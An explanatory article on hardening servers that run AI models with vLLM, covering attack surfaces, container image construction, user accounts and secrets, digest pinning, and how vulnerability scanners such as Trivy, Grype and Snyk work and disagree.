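# Hardening the servers that run AI models: container images, vulnerability scanning and isolation

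## What a model server consists of and where it can be attacked

A model server is a machine, or group of machines, that runs a trained AI model and answers requests for it over a network. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a model server computes the reply. Most of what runs on it is ordinary software, such as an operating system, a web server, Python packages and device drivers, so attackers can break into it in the same ways they break into other servers. Hardening means closing off those ways in and limiting how far an intruder can get if one still works. Who is responsible for hardening depends on where the model comes from. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* assigns the security of a managed model such as Gemini to the provider, but makes customers who run an open-source or self-trained model responsible at every layer. GKE is Google's hosted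 version of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

Suppose a company runs its own model server. It has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning that the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). It serves the model to customers with vLLM, an open-source inference server, which is the program that loads a model and answers requests. vLLM runs on one machine with eight GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. Another team in the company runs its own software on the same machine, such as a data-processing job and an internal web application. The model server is an ordinary one. AMD's *Example*, a deployment recipe, also uses vLLM on a single eight-GPU machine, to run the open-weight model Kimi K3. The company hasn't decided how to divide its GPUs. The model could use all eight, as in AMD's recipe, or leave some for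 the other team. The two teams could also share individual GPUs.

Both teams run their software in containers. A container is one or more processes with a restricted view of the machine. The Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) restricts this view with namespaces, which give a process its own view of files, processes, users or the network. All the containers on a machine still share one kernel, so a flaw in it can undo the separation between them.

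A container starts from an image, which packages the files it needs as a stack of read-only layers. Developers usually build an image by adding layers to someone else's, called the base image, so the new image inherits the base image's flaws. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, traced this inheritance across Docker Hub, the main public registry of images. Alpine, a small Linux base image, had 11.8 billion downloads, and images built on its layers had roughly 71 billion more. Users can refer to an image by a tag, such as `latest`, which the publisher can later move to a different image, or by a digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies one exact image.

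In Kubernetes, a machine is a node, and the smallest unit placed on a node is a pod. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as one or more containers that share storage and network and always run together. Each team in the example is a tenant, meaning a customer, team or workload that must not be able to read or alter another's data. The company probably gives each team its own Kubernetes namespace, an administrative grouping to which permissions and policies attach. A Kubernetes namespace is unrelated to Linux namespaces and provides no isolation by itself.

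### The path of one request

A customer's application sends a prompt over the internet. The request should first reach a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that passes on only the kinds of request the company wants to accept. vLLM's *Security* guide recommends using one. Kubernetes then forwards the request to the vLLM pod, on port 8000 in the sample configuration from vLLM's *Using Kubernetes*.

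vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes the processes that share the work inside the pod. The API server process reads the request, converts the text into tokens (the word fragments that a language model works with) and loads any image or recording the prompt links to. It passes the result to the engine core, a process that loops continuously, choosing which requests to advance in the next step. The engine core also manages the KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. The GPU workers, one process per GPU, do the arithmetic, and each loads its share of the model's weights at start-up. A model that spans all eight GPUs needs ten processes (one API server, one engine core and eight workers). Running four copies of a smaller model on two GPUs each takes seventeen processes, because every copy has its own engine core and, by default, its own API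 server, and one more process coordinates the copies.

vLLM's workers exchange partial results through PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch sends these messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Its developers chose this design partly for speed, and they expect operators to keep the traffic on a private network.

The Python code runs on top of compiled libraries from CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general computations on its GPUs. The image includes these libraries, but NVIDIA requires the GPU driver to be on the host, meaning the node's own operating system outside any container. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit therefore brings the GPU devices and the driver's files into the container. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the sequence. A low-level program called runC creates the container. Before the container's own software starts,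 runC calls a hook, a small program from the toolkit, and gives it access to the container's configuration file. The hook reads that file and calls another tool to add the right GPUs. These steps usually run with root privileges on the host, the highest a Linux user can have, and some of the settings in the configuration file come from the image.

Once the container is running, CUDA sets up memory and work queues on the GPU by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. The kernel passes them to the NVIDIA driver, part of which runs inside the kernel and has the same control over the machine as the kernel itself. The GPU works through its queue, the workers collect the results, and the answer goes back through the engine core and API server to the customer, a few tokens at a time.

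These parts depend on one another's versions. According to vLLM's *Using Docker*, an image with CUDA 13 normally needs a driver from NVIDIA's R580 series or newer, which needs Linux kernel 4.15 or newer. A compatibility mode supports some older drivers on selected professional and data-centre GPUs. An operator who wants a newer image may therefore have to update the host first, which also runs the other team's containers.

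### What an attacker wants

A thief has more reason to steal weights that the company has fine-tuned on its own data than the public weights in this example, which anyone can download. Even public weights are worth tampering with, because changing the server's copy changes what every customer gets back.

Prompts and outputs will often be worth more than the model's weights. They can contain contracts, medical questions or source code. They are readable in the server's memory and, if the company keeps them, in its logs. Google Cloud advises operators not to log the content of prompts and outputs unless company policy explicitly permits it.

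Attackers can also target the credentials in a model server. The sample configuration in vLLM's Kubernetes guide puts an access token for Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files, into an environment variable of the container, where any code running in the server can read it. By default, Kubernetes also places a token for its own control interface in every pod. Some attackers want the model server only as a route to other machines, and this second token can provide one if it has administrator rights. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for securing containerized AI applications* describes how an intruder with such a token can list the cluster's secrets and pods, reach internal services and take control of the whole cluster.

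An intruder can profit most directly from a model server by using its computing time, for example to mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs. Alibaba Cloud notes that this mining is hard to spot from ordinary business metrics because AI training also keeps GPUs busy.

### Four ways in

Anyone who can reach the server can send it a malicious request. The parts that parse complicated input are likely targets. vLLM can accept precomputed arrays of numbers in place of text, and a compressed array of a few hundred bytes can unpack into hundreds of gigabytes, so the server now checks the size before unpacking. An image link may instead point to the cloud's metadata service, an internal address that can give out credentials, and the server then fetches data that the attacker could not reach directly. A request may also reach a function that the company never meant to offer. vLLM's security guide warns that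 the server's API key protects standard paths, such as those beginning with `/v1`, but not the ones that pause generation or update the weights.

Other openings are mistakes in the code. A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability. One example is CVE-2026-48746, which Red Hat (2026) recorded in June. It let callers use vLLM's API without the configured key in versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. The fault involved the web-server packages that vLLM depends on. Operators can close such holes by updating promptly. The reverse proxy limits which requests reach the server, and network policies, which are Kubernetes rules for the connections a pod may receive or open, limit where a compromised server can connect.

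Prompt injection, in which hostile text steers the model's behaviour, is mostly a separate problem, since the software running the model still works as designed. It becomes a problem for the server when the model can run code. vLLM supports a demonstration tool that executes model-written Python in a container, which by default is not isolated from the host's network.

Some attackers rely on the company to download their code. An image on a public registry can pose as a build of PyTorch or TensorFlow. A model file can be just as dangerous if it uses pickle, a Python format for saving objects that can run arbitrary code as it loads. Alibaba Cloud recommends formats that cannot do this, such as safetensors, along with digital signatures on images and models. Even with a safe file format, a model's repository can supply code that runs on the server. The sample configuration for NVIDIA GPUs in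 vLLM's Kubernetes guide allows this through the option `--trust-remote-code`, which lets Python code from the repository run. The sample also names its image by the tag `latest`, which can be reassigned to a different image. A company that copied the sample into production would run whatever the publishers of the image and the model were offering when the pod started. Companies can defend against malicious files by choosing and building images from known sources, pinning exact digests and verifying signatures.

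vLLM depends on packages that depend on other packages, and an attacker who takes over any of them can put hostile code into its next release. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) shows how easily a build can pick up a new release unnoticed. The project's engineers would see a test pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no related change of their own, then discover hours later that the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines. That release was legitimate, but a hostile one could have entered the same way. The project now generates lock files that fix the version of every package, including indirect dependencies. Scanning tools are another defence, but a scanner that compares packages with lists of known vulnerabilities will not recognise newly published hostile code.

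The remaining way in is through the other team's containers. An attacker who breaks into that team's web application with a malicious request shares a kernel, a GPU driver and perhaps a GPU with the model server. The attacker can then try to exploit a flaw in the kernel or driver, or connect to PyTorch's unprotected ports if no network policy blocks it. The defence is isolation, which ranges from tighter container settings, through sandboxes and virtual machines that put another barrier in front of the host's kernel, to a GPU or a whole node reserved for one tenant. Tenants can also share a single vLLM server, with no container between them. If two customers' prompts share a KV cache, one customer can learn from response times whether the other has sent the same opening text. To prevent this, vLLM advises mixing a secret value for each tenant into the cache.

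### How model servers differ from ordinary web servers

An ordinary web server faces all of this as well, but its owner can cheaply give it its own virtual machine. Eight data-centre GPUs cost far more, and an idle one earns nothing, so owners look for ways to share them. Luu describes how the vLLM project cut eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs into 56 slices for its own testing, because most test jobs use small models. It used Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU into hardware partitions. The project calculated that this was in many cases much cheaper than renting smaller GPUs. Tenants with no reason to trust each other would save money the same way, but they would take on a risk that the project doesn't have, because all of its slices run its own tests.

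GPU access also tends to weaken a container's isolation. A typical web server needs no special hardware or root-level hook on the host. The official vLLM image for NVIDIA GPUs runs as root by default, for backward compatibility, though operators can choose an unprivileged user account included in the image. For AMD GPUs, the command in vLLM's Docker guide turns off seccomp, the kernel's filter on system calls. The guide's command for Intel GPUs uses `--privileged`, which removes nearly all of a container's restrictions. Operators can tighten some of these settings, but those in a hurry will copy the commands unchanged.

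The software also changes quickly. In June 2026 vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes, about 64 a day, and they aim to publish a release every two weeks. This pace brings users both fixes and new faults quickly. Version 0.20.0, released in May, broke one model on some multi-GPU systems and badly slowed another, and the project had to issue two emergency patches within days. Because security fixes arrive together with all the other changes, operators who delay an update to avoid new faults keep running software with known vulnerabilities.

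Model-serving images are also very large. NVIDIA's July 2026 *vLLM* container for x86 servers is 9.46 GB compressed, compared with a few megabytes for Alpine. Much of the difference comes from the CUDA libraries, which the server needs, but some of it is there for convenience. For example, vLLM's build by default produces code for every type of GPU, including those the company doesn't own. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 machine-learning containers from TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA and classed up to 80% of their size as bloat, meaning unnecessary code and dependencies. This bloat added vulnerabilities and slowed deployment.

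Those measurements are four years old, and the newer ones cover Docker Hub as a whole, not model servers in particular. Kapelinski and colleagues scanned the 52,895 images whose flaws would spread furthest and found at least one known vulnerability in 96.3% of them and a critical one in 93.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a scanner counts a flawed package even if the server never loads it. Somebody still has to check each finding and decide what to do about it, and leaving a package out of the image avoids that work.

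## Building a small, current container image for model serving

Developers specify an image's contents in a Dockerfile, a text file of build instructions. The build starts from the base image given on the `FROM` line and follows the instructions in order, adding a layer for each. `RUN` executes a command, such as one that installs packages, and its layer holds the files that the command created or changed. `COPY` adds the developer's own files. Instructions that only change settings, such as which program to start, add an empty layer.

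Most of an image's size usually comes from the layers added to the base image. Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), in *ML in a Box*, tried to build 1,803 Dockerfiles from open-source machine-learning projects and succeeded with 739. The images for serving a model had a median size of 1.72 GB, and the base image made up only about 16% of that. A typical `RUN` layer took 228 MB and a typical `COPY` layer 127 MB. A company that only switches to a smaller base image will often save little space. vLLM's image differs from most of these because its base already includes the CUDA toolkit.

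Image layers are read-only, so a later instruction can hide a file but can't remove it. If one instruction installs a compiler and the next deletes it, the compiler still takes up space in the earlier layer, and anyone who downloads the image can recover it. The usual remedy is a multi-stage build, in which the Dockerfile has several `FROM` lines that each start a separate stage. An early stage contains the compilers and builds the program. The last stage starts from a smaller base and uses `COPY --from` to copy in just the finished program. Only the last stage's layers end up in the deployed image. Amazon Web Services also recommends `COPY --from` for taking selected files from another image in a registry.

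### Choosing a base image

Base images differ mainly in how much of an ordinary operating system they include, and distroless images leave out nearly all of it. According to InfoQ (2025), Google's smallest distroless image is about 2 MB, roughly half the size of Alpine and less than 2% of the size of a standard Debian image. The sizes in this table are derived from that comparison.

| Base image | Contents | C library | Smallest size | Updates |
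|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Shell, package manager, many utilities | glibc | Over 100 MB | Security fixes for stable package versions |
| Debian slim | The same, without manuals and similar files | glibc | Less than Debian | As for Debian |
| Alpine | Shell, package manager, few utilities | musl | About 4 MB | Faster releases with newer package versions |
| Google's distroless | Runtime libraries only | glibc, or none in the smallest | About 2 MB | Follows Debian's packages |
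| Commercially hardened | Usually the application and its runtime libraries | glibc or musl | Depends on the application | Frequent rebuilds, often nightly |

Compiled programs rely on a C library for basic functions, and those compiled for glibc often won't run with musl, the C library in Alpine. This rules out Alpine for the vLLM container, because PyTorch's ready-made GPU packages and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries are built for glibc. Sarus' *Creating custom Docker images with CUDA*, a guide for a container system used on supercomputers, lists NVIDIA's ready-made CUDA images only for Ubuntu and CentOS. Alpine could still suit the reverse proxy in front of vLLM. The 2 MB distroless image won't work for vLLM either, because it is meant for self-contained programs and has no Python.

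Alpine's security record looks better than Debian's partly because the two projects report flaws differently. *SBOMproof* (2025) compared 20 popular containers in their Debian and Alpine versions. The Debian versions had about five times as many packages and CVEs. Alpine's packages were often newer, which explains some of the gap in CVEs. But Alpine's tracker lists a flaw only once a fix exists for that release, while Debian's also lists unfixed flaws. For a similar version of the download tool wget, Debian's tracker listed two CVEs and Alpine's listed none.

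Companies such as Chainguard and Minimus sell stripped-down images and keep them up to date. Docker has made its own hardened images free and builds them on Debian and Alpine. Docker's *Why We Chose the Harder Path* criticises rivals for creating new Linux distributions that customers have never tested or audited. Docker has a commercial interest in that argument, but it raises a fair question for GPU servers, where a small difference in library versions can stop PyTorch from working.

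For a GPU server, the base image also has to supply CUDA. NVIDIA's *Container images* describes three variants, each building on the one before. `base` has little more than the library that starts CUDA programs. `runtime` adds the toolkit's shared libraries, including the mathematical routines and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. `devel` adds compilers, debugging tools and header files. Since release 26.01, NVIDIA's deep-learning base image has also come in a smaller `inference-runtime` variant for production and an `inference-devel` variant with header files. AWS's *Build Custom Images using Base DLC* describes a similar choice on Amazon's Linux distribution, with a `runtime` image that has no compilers.

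NVIDIA's *Appendix A* describes hardened Ubuntu containers that follow a STIG, a US Department of Defense security configuration standard, and are rebuilt every six hours. These containers have tighter settings and fresh patches, but they aren't necessarily small. NVIDIA uses distroless images for other components, such as the GPU Operator, which manages drivers and related software on Kubernetes nodes. The driver image has to match the node's operating system, so NVIDIA supplies hardened versions for Ubuntu and Red Hat.

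### The example's image, layer by layer

The lowest layers of the example company's vLLM image hold Ubuntu. They are small compared with the other layers but contain many packages. The public PyTorch image has a similar structure. In September 2026, Minimus' *pytorch* counted 118 packages in that image's base layer and 127 in the layers above it. A running server has little use for many of the base packages, such as the package manager.

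A multi-stage build can keep the CUDA toolkit's compilers out of the final image. vLLM uses one, as the diagram in vLLM's *Dockerfile* shows, but the version of the Dockerfile quoted in the forum thread *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version* uses NVIDIA's `devel` image, which includes the compilers, for the final stage as well. According to a comment in the file, the final stage should go back to the small `base` image once FlashInfer's precompiled package works properly.

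The image also needs Python and PyTorch, which sit above CUDA. As a rough guide to how small it can get, the standard version of Chainguard's hardened *pytorch* image is 2.88 GB compressed, while the version with a shell, package manager and development tools is 4.24 GB. vLLM adds its own code on top of PyTorch, so its image is unlikely to fall much below 3 GB compressed unless the company compiles a smaller PyTorch.

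The top layers contain vLLM, its other Python packages and its GPU routines. The company can make these layers smaller by using the `torch_cuda_arch_list` option to build only for the GPUs it owns. An example vLLM build for ARM servers, limited to two GPU generations, is 6.93 GB. A user in *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?* reported that the official image was nearly twice that size. The GPU list probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the two builds also differ in other ways.

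Projects that support machines both with and without GPUs can make a similar saving by publishing a separate image for each, so that the CPU-only image contains no CUDA libraries. Jebari and colleagues found seven improvements in projects with efficient builds, and this was the most common.

### Why the compiler stays

vLLM compiles some of its GPU code when the server starts. In *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?*, a reply from the project explains that torch.compile, Triton and FlashInfer all do this, to suit the particular model and hardware. The alternative would be a gigantic program file with code for every combination. The image therefore needs nvcc, NVIDIA's compiler, and gcc, a general-purpose one. The same reply accepts that a slimmer Dockerfile is possible and says that the team has other priorities.

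Removing these tools can stop the server from starting. A user in *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?* had no CUDA header files installed, and FlashInfer failed when it called nvcc at start-up. vLLM can save its compiled code on a volume (storage that outlasts the container) so the next container starts faster, but some changes invalidate the saved code, and the server then has to compile again.

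bbartels (2025), in *[CI/build] Moves source compilation to build stage*, proposed moving the remaining compilation from source into the build stage, so that the final image could omit other build tools, such as git. The proposal was closed without being merged. A company can make the same change in its own Dockerfile, but must then maintain that file through vLLM's frequent releases.

Automatic trimming tools are a riskier option. They monitor a running container and delete every file that it doesn't open. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* reports that one such tool, DockerSlim, deleted GPU libraries that the containers needed. A modified version of another tool, Cimplifier, worked, but only for the recorded task. If the example company recorded vLLM answering only text prompts, a tool like this could delete the code for reading images, and customers' image requests would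 fail. These tools also keep or delete whole files. In several of the paper's containers, the GPU library cuDNN took up about 1.55 GB, although the task mostly used one 155 KB file from it.

### User accounts, writable files and secrets

A process that runs as root inside a container can alter almost any file there, including the server's own code. Running as root also makes it easier to attack the host through a flaw in the container's isolation. Kapelinski and colleagues found that 79.1% of the widely used images they scanned had no dedicated user account to run the process instead.

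The unprivileged account in vLLM's image has user ID 2000. Operators can select it at start-up or build a variant, `vllm-openai-nonroot`, that uses it by default. The account belongs to group 0, the root group, which gives it access to certain files but not root's powers. In Kubernetes, the `runAsNonRoot` setting prevents a container from starting if it would run as root. Buyers of hardened images also need to check which account the image uses. Minimus' *vllm-openai* runs as root "to support required functions", like the public image. Minimus also states in its terms that the word "hardened" does not guarantee ongoing security or an absence of vulnerabilities.

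Kubernetes can also make the container's file system read-only, so that an intruder can't replace the server's code or install tools there. vLLM still has to write temporary files, downloaded models and compiled GPU code, among other files, so the operator provides a separate writable volume for each. The server later runs the compiled code it has written, so if several containers reuse that volume, an intruder in one could leave code for the next to run. Giving each pod its own temporary volume avoids this problem, but the server then has to compile the code again every time a pod starts.

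Model weights belong on a volume too. Copying them into the image makes it much larger and forces a rebuild whenever the model changes. After the weights are downloaded, the server only needs to read them, so the operator can mount that volume read-only. Because the image's digest no longer covers the weights, the company has to record their exact version separately.

Secrets should never enter an image layer, since deleting them in a later layer doesn't remove them from the earlier one. One scanner flagged a possible credential in an environment variable or file in 19.5% of the images that Kapelinski and colleagues examined, though nobody checked how many were real. In vLLM's instructions, the user supplies the Hugging Face token when starting the container, which keeps it out of the image. If a build needs a password, such as one for a private package registry, Docker can make it available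 to a single `RUN` instruction without storing it in the layer.

### Pinning a digest and staying current

A company that deploys an image by its digest instead of a movable tag knows it is running exactly what it tested. NVIDIA has withdrawn the `latest` tag for its CUDA images, so a Dockerfile that relies on it now fails. A version tag is better than `latest`, but publishers can move version tags too.

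The drawback of pinning is that the image stays the same when researchers find flaws in it. Chainguard demonstrates this with its own Java image. A scan of a current build usually returns few findings or none, while a scan of a build from October 2024 returns considerably more, most of which are fixed in newer packages. The survey by Kapelinski and colleagues found the same pattern in other publishers' images, with a median of 414 vulnerabilities in images updated within the past year and 1,085 in older ones. Rebuilding the older images might not close the whole gap, because some of their publishers were probably careless from the start.

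The solution is to keep the base image pinned to a digest and update that digest often. A tool such as Chainguard's Digestabot checks the base image's tag and, when the tag points to a new digest, proposes the matching change to the company's Dockerfile. The company's automated tests then build the new image, start vLLM on a GPU and send it some requests. If the tests pass, an engineer approves the change and Kubernetes replaces the running pods. Until the pods are replaced, they keep running the old software, even if the registry has a newer image.

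The company should also rebuild its image on a schedule, because its own `RUN` instructions install packages that need updates. A rebuild can silently skip those updates, since Docker reuses a stored layer if the layer below it, the text of the instruction and any copied files are all unchanged. An instruction to install the latest Ubuntu updates has the same text every week, so Docker may reuse last month's result. A new base image forces every later instruction to run again, but if the base hasn't changed, the scheduled rebuild has to switch off this reuse. vLLM's Python packages need separate updates because lock files hold them at fixed versions.

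Publishers update their images on different schedules. Chainguard rebuilds its images every night. Every 30 days, NVIDIA updates the production versions of the model-serving containers it offers through Microsoft's Azure cloud. It doesn't publish a production version with a known critical or high-severity vulnerability, apart from documented exceptions such as a flaw with no fix yet. The example company could check for new digests nightly and deploy weekly. New vLLM releases need longer testing than patched Ubuntu packages, given the faults in version 0.20.0.

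### What a smaller image does for security

The most favourable figures come from companies that sell small images. In *Beyond Zero*, Fernandez, Hegde and Smyth (2024) compared the official PyTorch image with their employer Chainguard's version, which had about 75 packages instead of 200, had about 400 executables instead of 1,400, and was half the size. They found 1 critical, 5 high, 40 medium and more than 50 low-severity vulnerabilities in the official image, and said that Chainguard's images frequently have none. In September 2026, Minimus counted 44 packages in its PyTorch image and 245 in the public one, but still listed medium-severity flaws in Python itself. Docker advertises "up-to 95 percent" fewer vulnerabilities.

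Anyone can check the package counts, but the vulnerability counts are harder to compare because they depend on the scanner and the day of the scan. Sellers also publish advisories that scanners use to filter out findings that don't apply to the sellers' images. Even when these are accurate, an image without them will look worse in the same scan.

Independent measurements also show large reductions. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* reports that removing unused files from 15 containers, with images from 2020 to 2022, eliminated 66% to 99% of their known vulnerabilities. The best result was for TensorFlow Serving, an inference server, which went from 887 findings to 8. But 462 of the 887 came from one small package, linux-libc-dev, which contains header files that describe the kernel to a compiler. A container uses the host's kernel, so deleting these files removed 462 findings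 without making the container harder to attack.

Trimming looks less effective against the most serious flaws. Summing the study's figures for all 15 containers shows that total findings fell by 76%, but critical ones fell by only 21%, from 250 to 197. Several containers used the same image, so these sums count some flaws more than once. Each of the two containers for TorchServe, then PyTorch's inference server, had one critical finding, which remained after trimming. The trimming kept every file that the task used, and most of the critical flaws were in those files.

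The example company's most exposed code is vLLM itself, which can't be trimmed from the image. Even the smallest possible image would have contained the flaw that let callers skip vLLM's API key. Scanners may also understate the risk from machine-learning packages, which made up 53% to 97% of the containers' size but had few reported CVEs. The researchers couldn't tell whether these packages were safer or had just received less scrutiny.

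A small image can hinder an attacker who gets in. Many attacks run commands through a shell or fetch tools with a download program, and those steps fail if the image has neither. This helps most with a self-contained program in a distroless image. It helps less with vLLM, which needs Python and usually compilers as well. An attacker can use Python to open network connections and run any code. The more dependable benefit of a small image is that the company has fewer packages to track, so its engineers are more likely to notice a serious flaw in one and can rebuild sooner.

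The evidence for also cutting unused code out of individual programs is weaker. Developers of tools that do this often measure success by counting the remaining gadgets, which are fragments of existing code that an attacker can chain together after corrupting a program's memory. *Is Less Really More?* (2019) points out that the count can fall sharply while every gadget the attacker needs remains. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested ten tools and found that they handled complex programs badly and did little for security. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that many tools keep only the code that a set of sample inputs uses, which can remove wanted functions and create new vulnerabilities. Leaving out a whole package is safer because a server that needs it will usually fail with a clear error.

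## How scanners find known vulnerabilities in images and dependencies

Even a carefully built vLLM image contains hundreds of packages, and researchers keep finding flaws in them. A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in an image and compares them with published vulnerabilities. It doesn't attack the software or search its code for new flaws. It will miss a flaw if nobody has published it or if the affected package isn't on the scanner's list.

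### A scan step by step

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. When the example company scans its vLLM image, Trivy first fetches the image's layers and reads their files. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) describes how scanners in general handle this stage, listing the packages in each layer and then storing the lists together.

Trivy also identifies the Linux distribution, in this case Ubuntu, and its release. It needs both to find the right advisories, notices that name a flawed package, the affected versions and usually the version with the fix. Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning* lists a separate source for each distribution, such as Ubuntu's CVE tracker or Debian's security tracker. If detection fails, the user can name the distribution with the `--distro` option.

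A scanner builds its package list from records that installers leave behind. Ubuntu's package manager keeps a database of everything it has installed. Python's installers create a directory for each package containing a file called `METADATA`. Trivy searches the image for these files and reads each package's name and version from them, without examining the package's code.

Trivy can save the finished list as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in an image. The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. A company that keeps the SBOM can check it against new advisories without unpacking the image again.

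Trivy then looks up each component. It checks packages from Ubuntu's package manager only against Ubuntu's advisories, and packages from pip, Python's usual installer, against GitHub's advisory database. If the installed version falls within an affected range, Trivy reports the package, the CVE, a severity rating, the installed version and any fixed version. In a sample report from the documentation, curl 7.61.0-r0 matches CVE-2018-14618, an overflow in curl's password handling that version 7.61.1-r0 fixes.

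### Backported fixes

A scanner can give a wrong result if it checks a package's version number but ignores where the package came from. CVE-2023-32681 affects versions of Requests, a Python library for making web requests, before 2.31.0. If the company had installed Requests 2.20.0 with pip, the version number alone would be enough to show that the image has the flaw, because 2.20.0 is lower than 2.31.0.

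Red Hat's Universal Base Image 8 also contains Requests 2.20.0, but installed through Red Hat's package manager. Distributions generally keep the same version of a package throughout a release, because a new version could break other software. When a flaw appears, they add the fix to the old version, which is called backporting. Red Hat did this for Requests in package version 2.20.0-3, where the 3 is Red Hat's revision number. The Python record still gives the version as 2.20.0, so a scanner that compared it with 2.31.0 would report a flaw that Red Hat had already fixed.

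Trivy avoids the mistake by using only Red Hat's advisories for packages that Red Hat's package manager installed. It therefore misses a flaw if the distribution's advisory is late or never appears. Users can set `--detection-priority comprehensive` to include the original project's advisories as well, but this produces more false alarms.

### Trivy, Grype and Snyk

Grype and Snyk are two other widely used scanners. Grype is an open-source tool from Anchore, which also makes Syft, a program that produces SBOMs. Snyk is a commercial service with its own vulnerability database.

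| | Trivy | Grype | Snyk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory sources | Each distribution's own for its packages, GitHub's for Python | Database compiled by Anchore | Snyk's own database |
| Dependency graph | Separates direct from indirect dependencies where the records allow | Uses Syft's record of which installed Python packages need which others | Analyses the graph of each project or image |
| Fix advice | The fixed version | The fixed version | A newer base-image tag or package version |
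| SBOMs | Reads and writes them | Reads them, and Syft writes them | Paid subscriptions only, as of 2025 |
| Licence | Open source | Open source | Commercial service with an open-source command-line tool |

A dependency graph records which packages each package needs. When a flaw is in a package the company never chose itself, the engineer can use the graph to see which direct dependency brought it in, and may have to update that dependency instead. The quality of the graph depends on the records available. According to Anchore's documentation page *Python*, Syft can extract complete links from the lock files of some Python tools, such as uv, but not from those of Pipenv.

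According to *Closing the Gap* (2026), Snyk and similar products usually recommend a single change, such as moving to a newer base-image tag. This advice suits an ordinary web application better than a GPU server, where a newer CUDA base image may not work with the host's driver.

### How far scanners disagree

Churakova and her colleagues ran seven scanners on the same 48 images from Docker Hub. They picked 32 images at random, plus the 8 with the most vulnerabilities according to Docker Hub and 8 that supposedly had none. For each pair of scanners, they divided the number of findings that both reported by the number that at least one reported. The result ranges from 0, for no findings in common, to 1, for identical findings.

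Trivy and Grype agreed most, with a score of 0.694. They reported similar totals, so roughly four in five of each scanner's findings also appeared in the other's report. Snyk scored 0.379 with Trivy and 0.355 with Grype. No finding appeared in all seven reports. Total findings ranged from 191 for Vexy to 18,680 for DepScan, and every tool reported at least one vulnerability in the supposedly clean images.

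The choice of database seems to explain much of this. Pairs of scanners that shared more databases tended to have more similar results, with a correlation of 0.88. However, the researchers compared only the databases' names, not their contents.

Some of the disagreement also comes from scanners using different names for the same flaw. One flaw in Jinja, a Python template library, has a CVE number, a GitHub identifier and a Snyk identifier, so a simple comparison counts it as three flaws. But counting only findings with CVE numbers raised the score for Trivy and Grype to just 0.76 and hardly changed the score for Trivy and Snyk.

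Sometimes one package accounts for nearly all of the difference between scanners' results. *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020) compared three older scanners and found 4,453 vulnerabilities that only Anchore's scanner reported. All but 10 were in linux-libc-dev, the package of kernel header files that also inflated the count for TensorFlow Serving. One of the other scanners used only Debian's advisories for this package, and the third reported nothing for it.

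Kapelinski and colleagues found even less agreement in their much larger survey, which used Trivy, Grype and Google's OSV-Scanner. All three scanners reported only 2.7% of the 80.7 million distinct findings, and 66.8% appeared in just one scanner's results. Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because copies running in parallel competed for one cache. Those failures lowered the overlap, but probably only by a percentage point or so. Such failures are also a risk for anyone who runs many scans in parallel, because a failed scan can look like a clean one if nobody checks that it finished.

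The best single scanner in the survey found 66.9% of the three scanners' combined findings, and the researchers recommend using at least two with different databases. That would catch more real flaws but also include both scanners' mistakes. Neither study checked by hand which findings were correct, so a longer report isn't necessarily better.

Scanners agree much more closely when they start from an exact list of packages. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested Trivy and Syft on the lock files of open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. The two tools produced identical package lists for every project. Trivy then reported 5,555 vulnerabilities across the projects, and Grype reported 5,615 using Syft's lists.

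Without a lock file, the tools can miss most of a project's packages. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Gym, a reinforcement-learning library from OpenAI. Its requirements file named 15 packages, but Trivy and Syft listed only the 5 with exact version numbers. A lock file listed 32 packages, including indirect dependencies. Scanning the finished image as well as the source code helps because every package installed in the image has a specific version.

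### What scanners miss

Python packages usually arrive as wheels, which are archives of ready-to-use files. A wheel often includes compiled libraries from other projects, and its `METADATA` file doesn't list them. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) gives the example of Pillow, a popular image-processing package whose wheel contains 16 such libraries. Neither Syft nor Grype detected any of them. The security company Endor Labs coined the term "phantom dependencies" for such components.

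*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages bundle libraries from other projects. But so many other packages depend on those packages that bundling affects 28% of PyPI, the public Python package index. Some of the bundled libraries come from CentOS 7, a Linux distribution that stopped receiving security patches in June 2024.

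The researchers identified each library by hashing its program code, which Python's packaging tools leave unchanged, and looking up the hash in a database of old distribution packages. If they found no match, they usually got the version by calling a function in the library. They then searched for only ten known vulnerabilities. In 39 packages, which together had more than 47 million downloads a month, the latest release contained one of the ten in code that the package could call.

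A scanner that read only the version number of a bundled library would make the opposite error, flagging packages that aren't vulnerable. Of the 70 packages that bundled PCRE2, a text-matching library, 61 had a version affected by a particular flaw, but only 2 were vulnerable. Most of the rest had copied PCRE2 from a distribution that had backported the fix.

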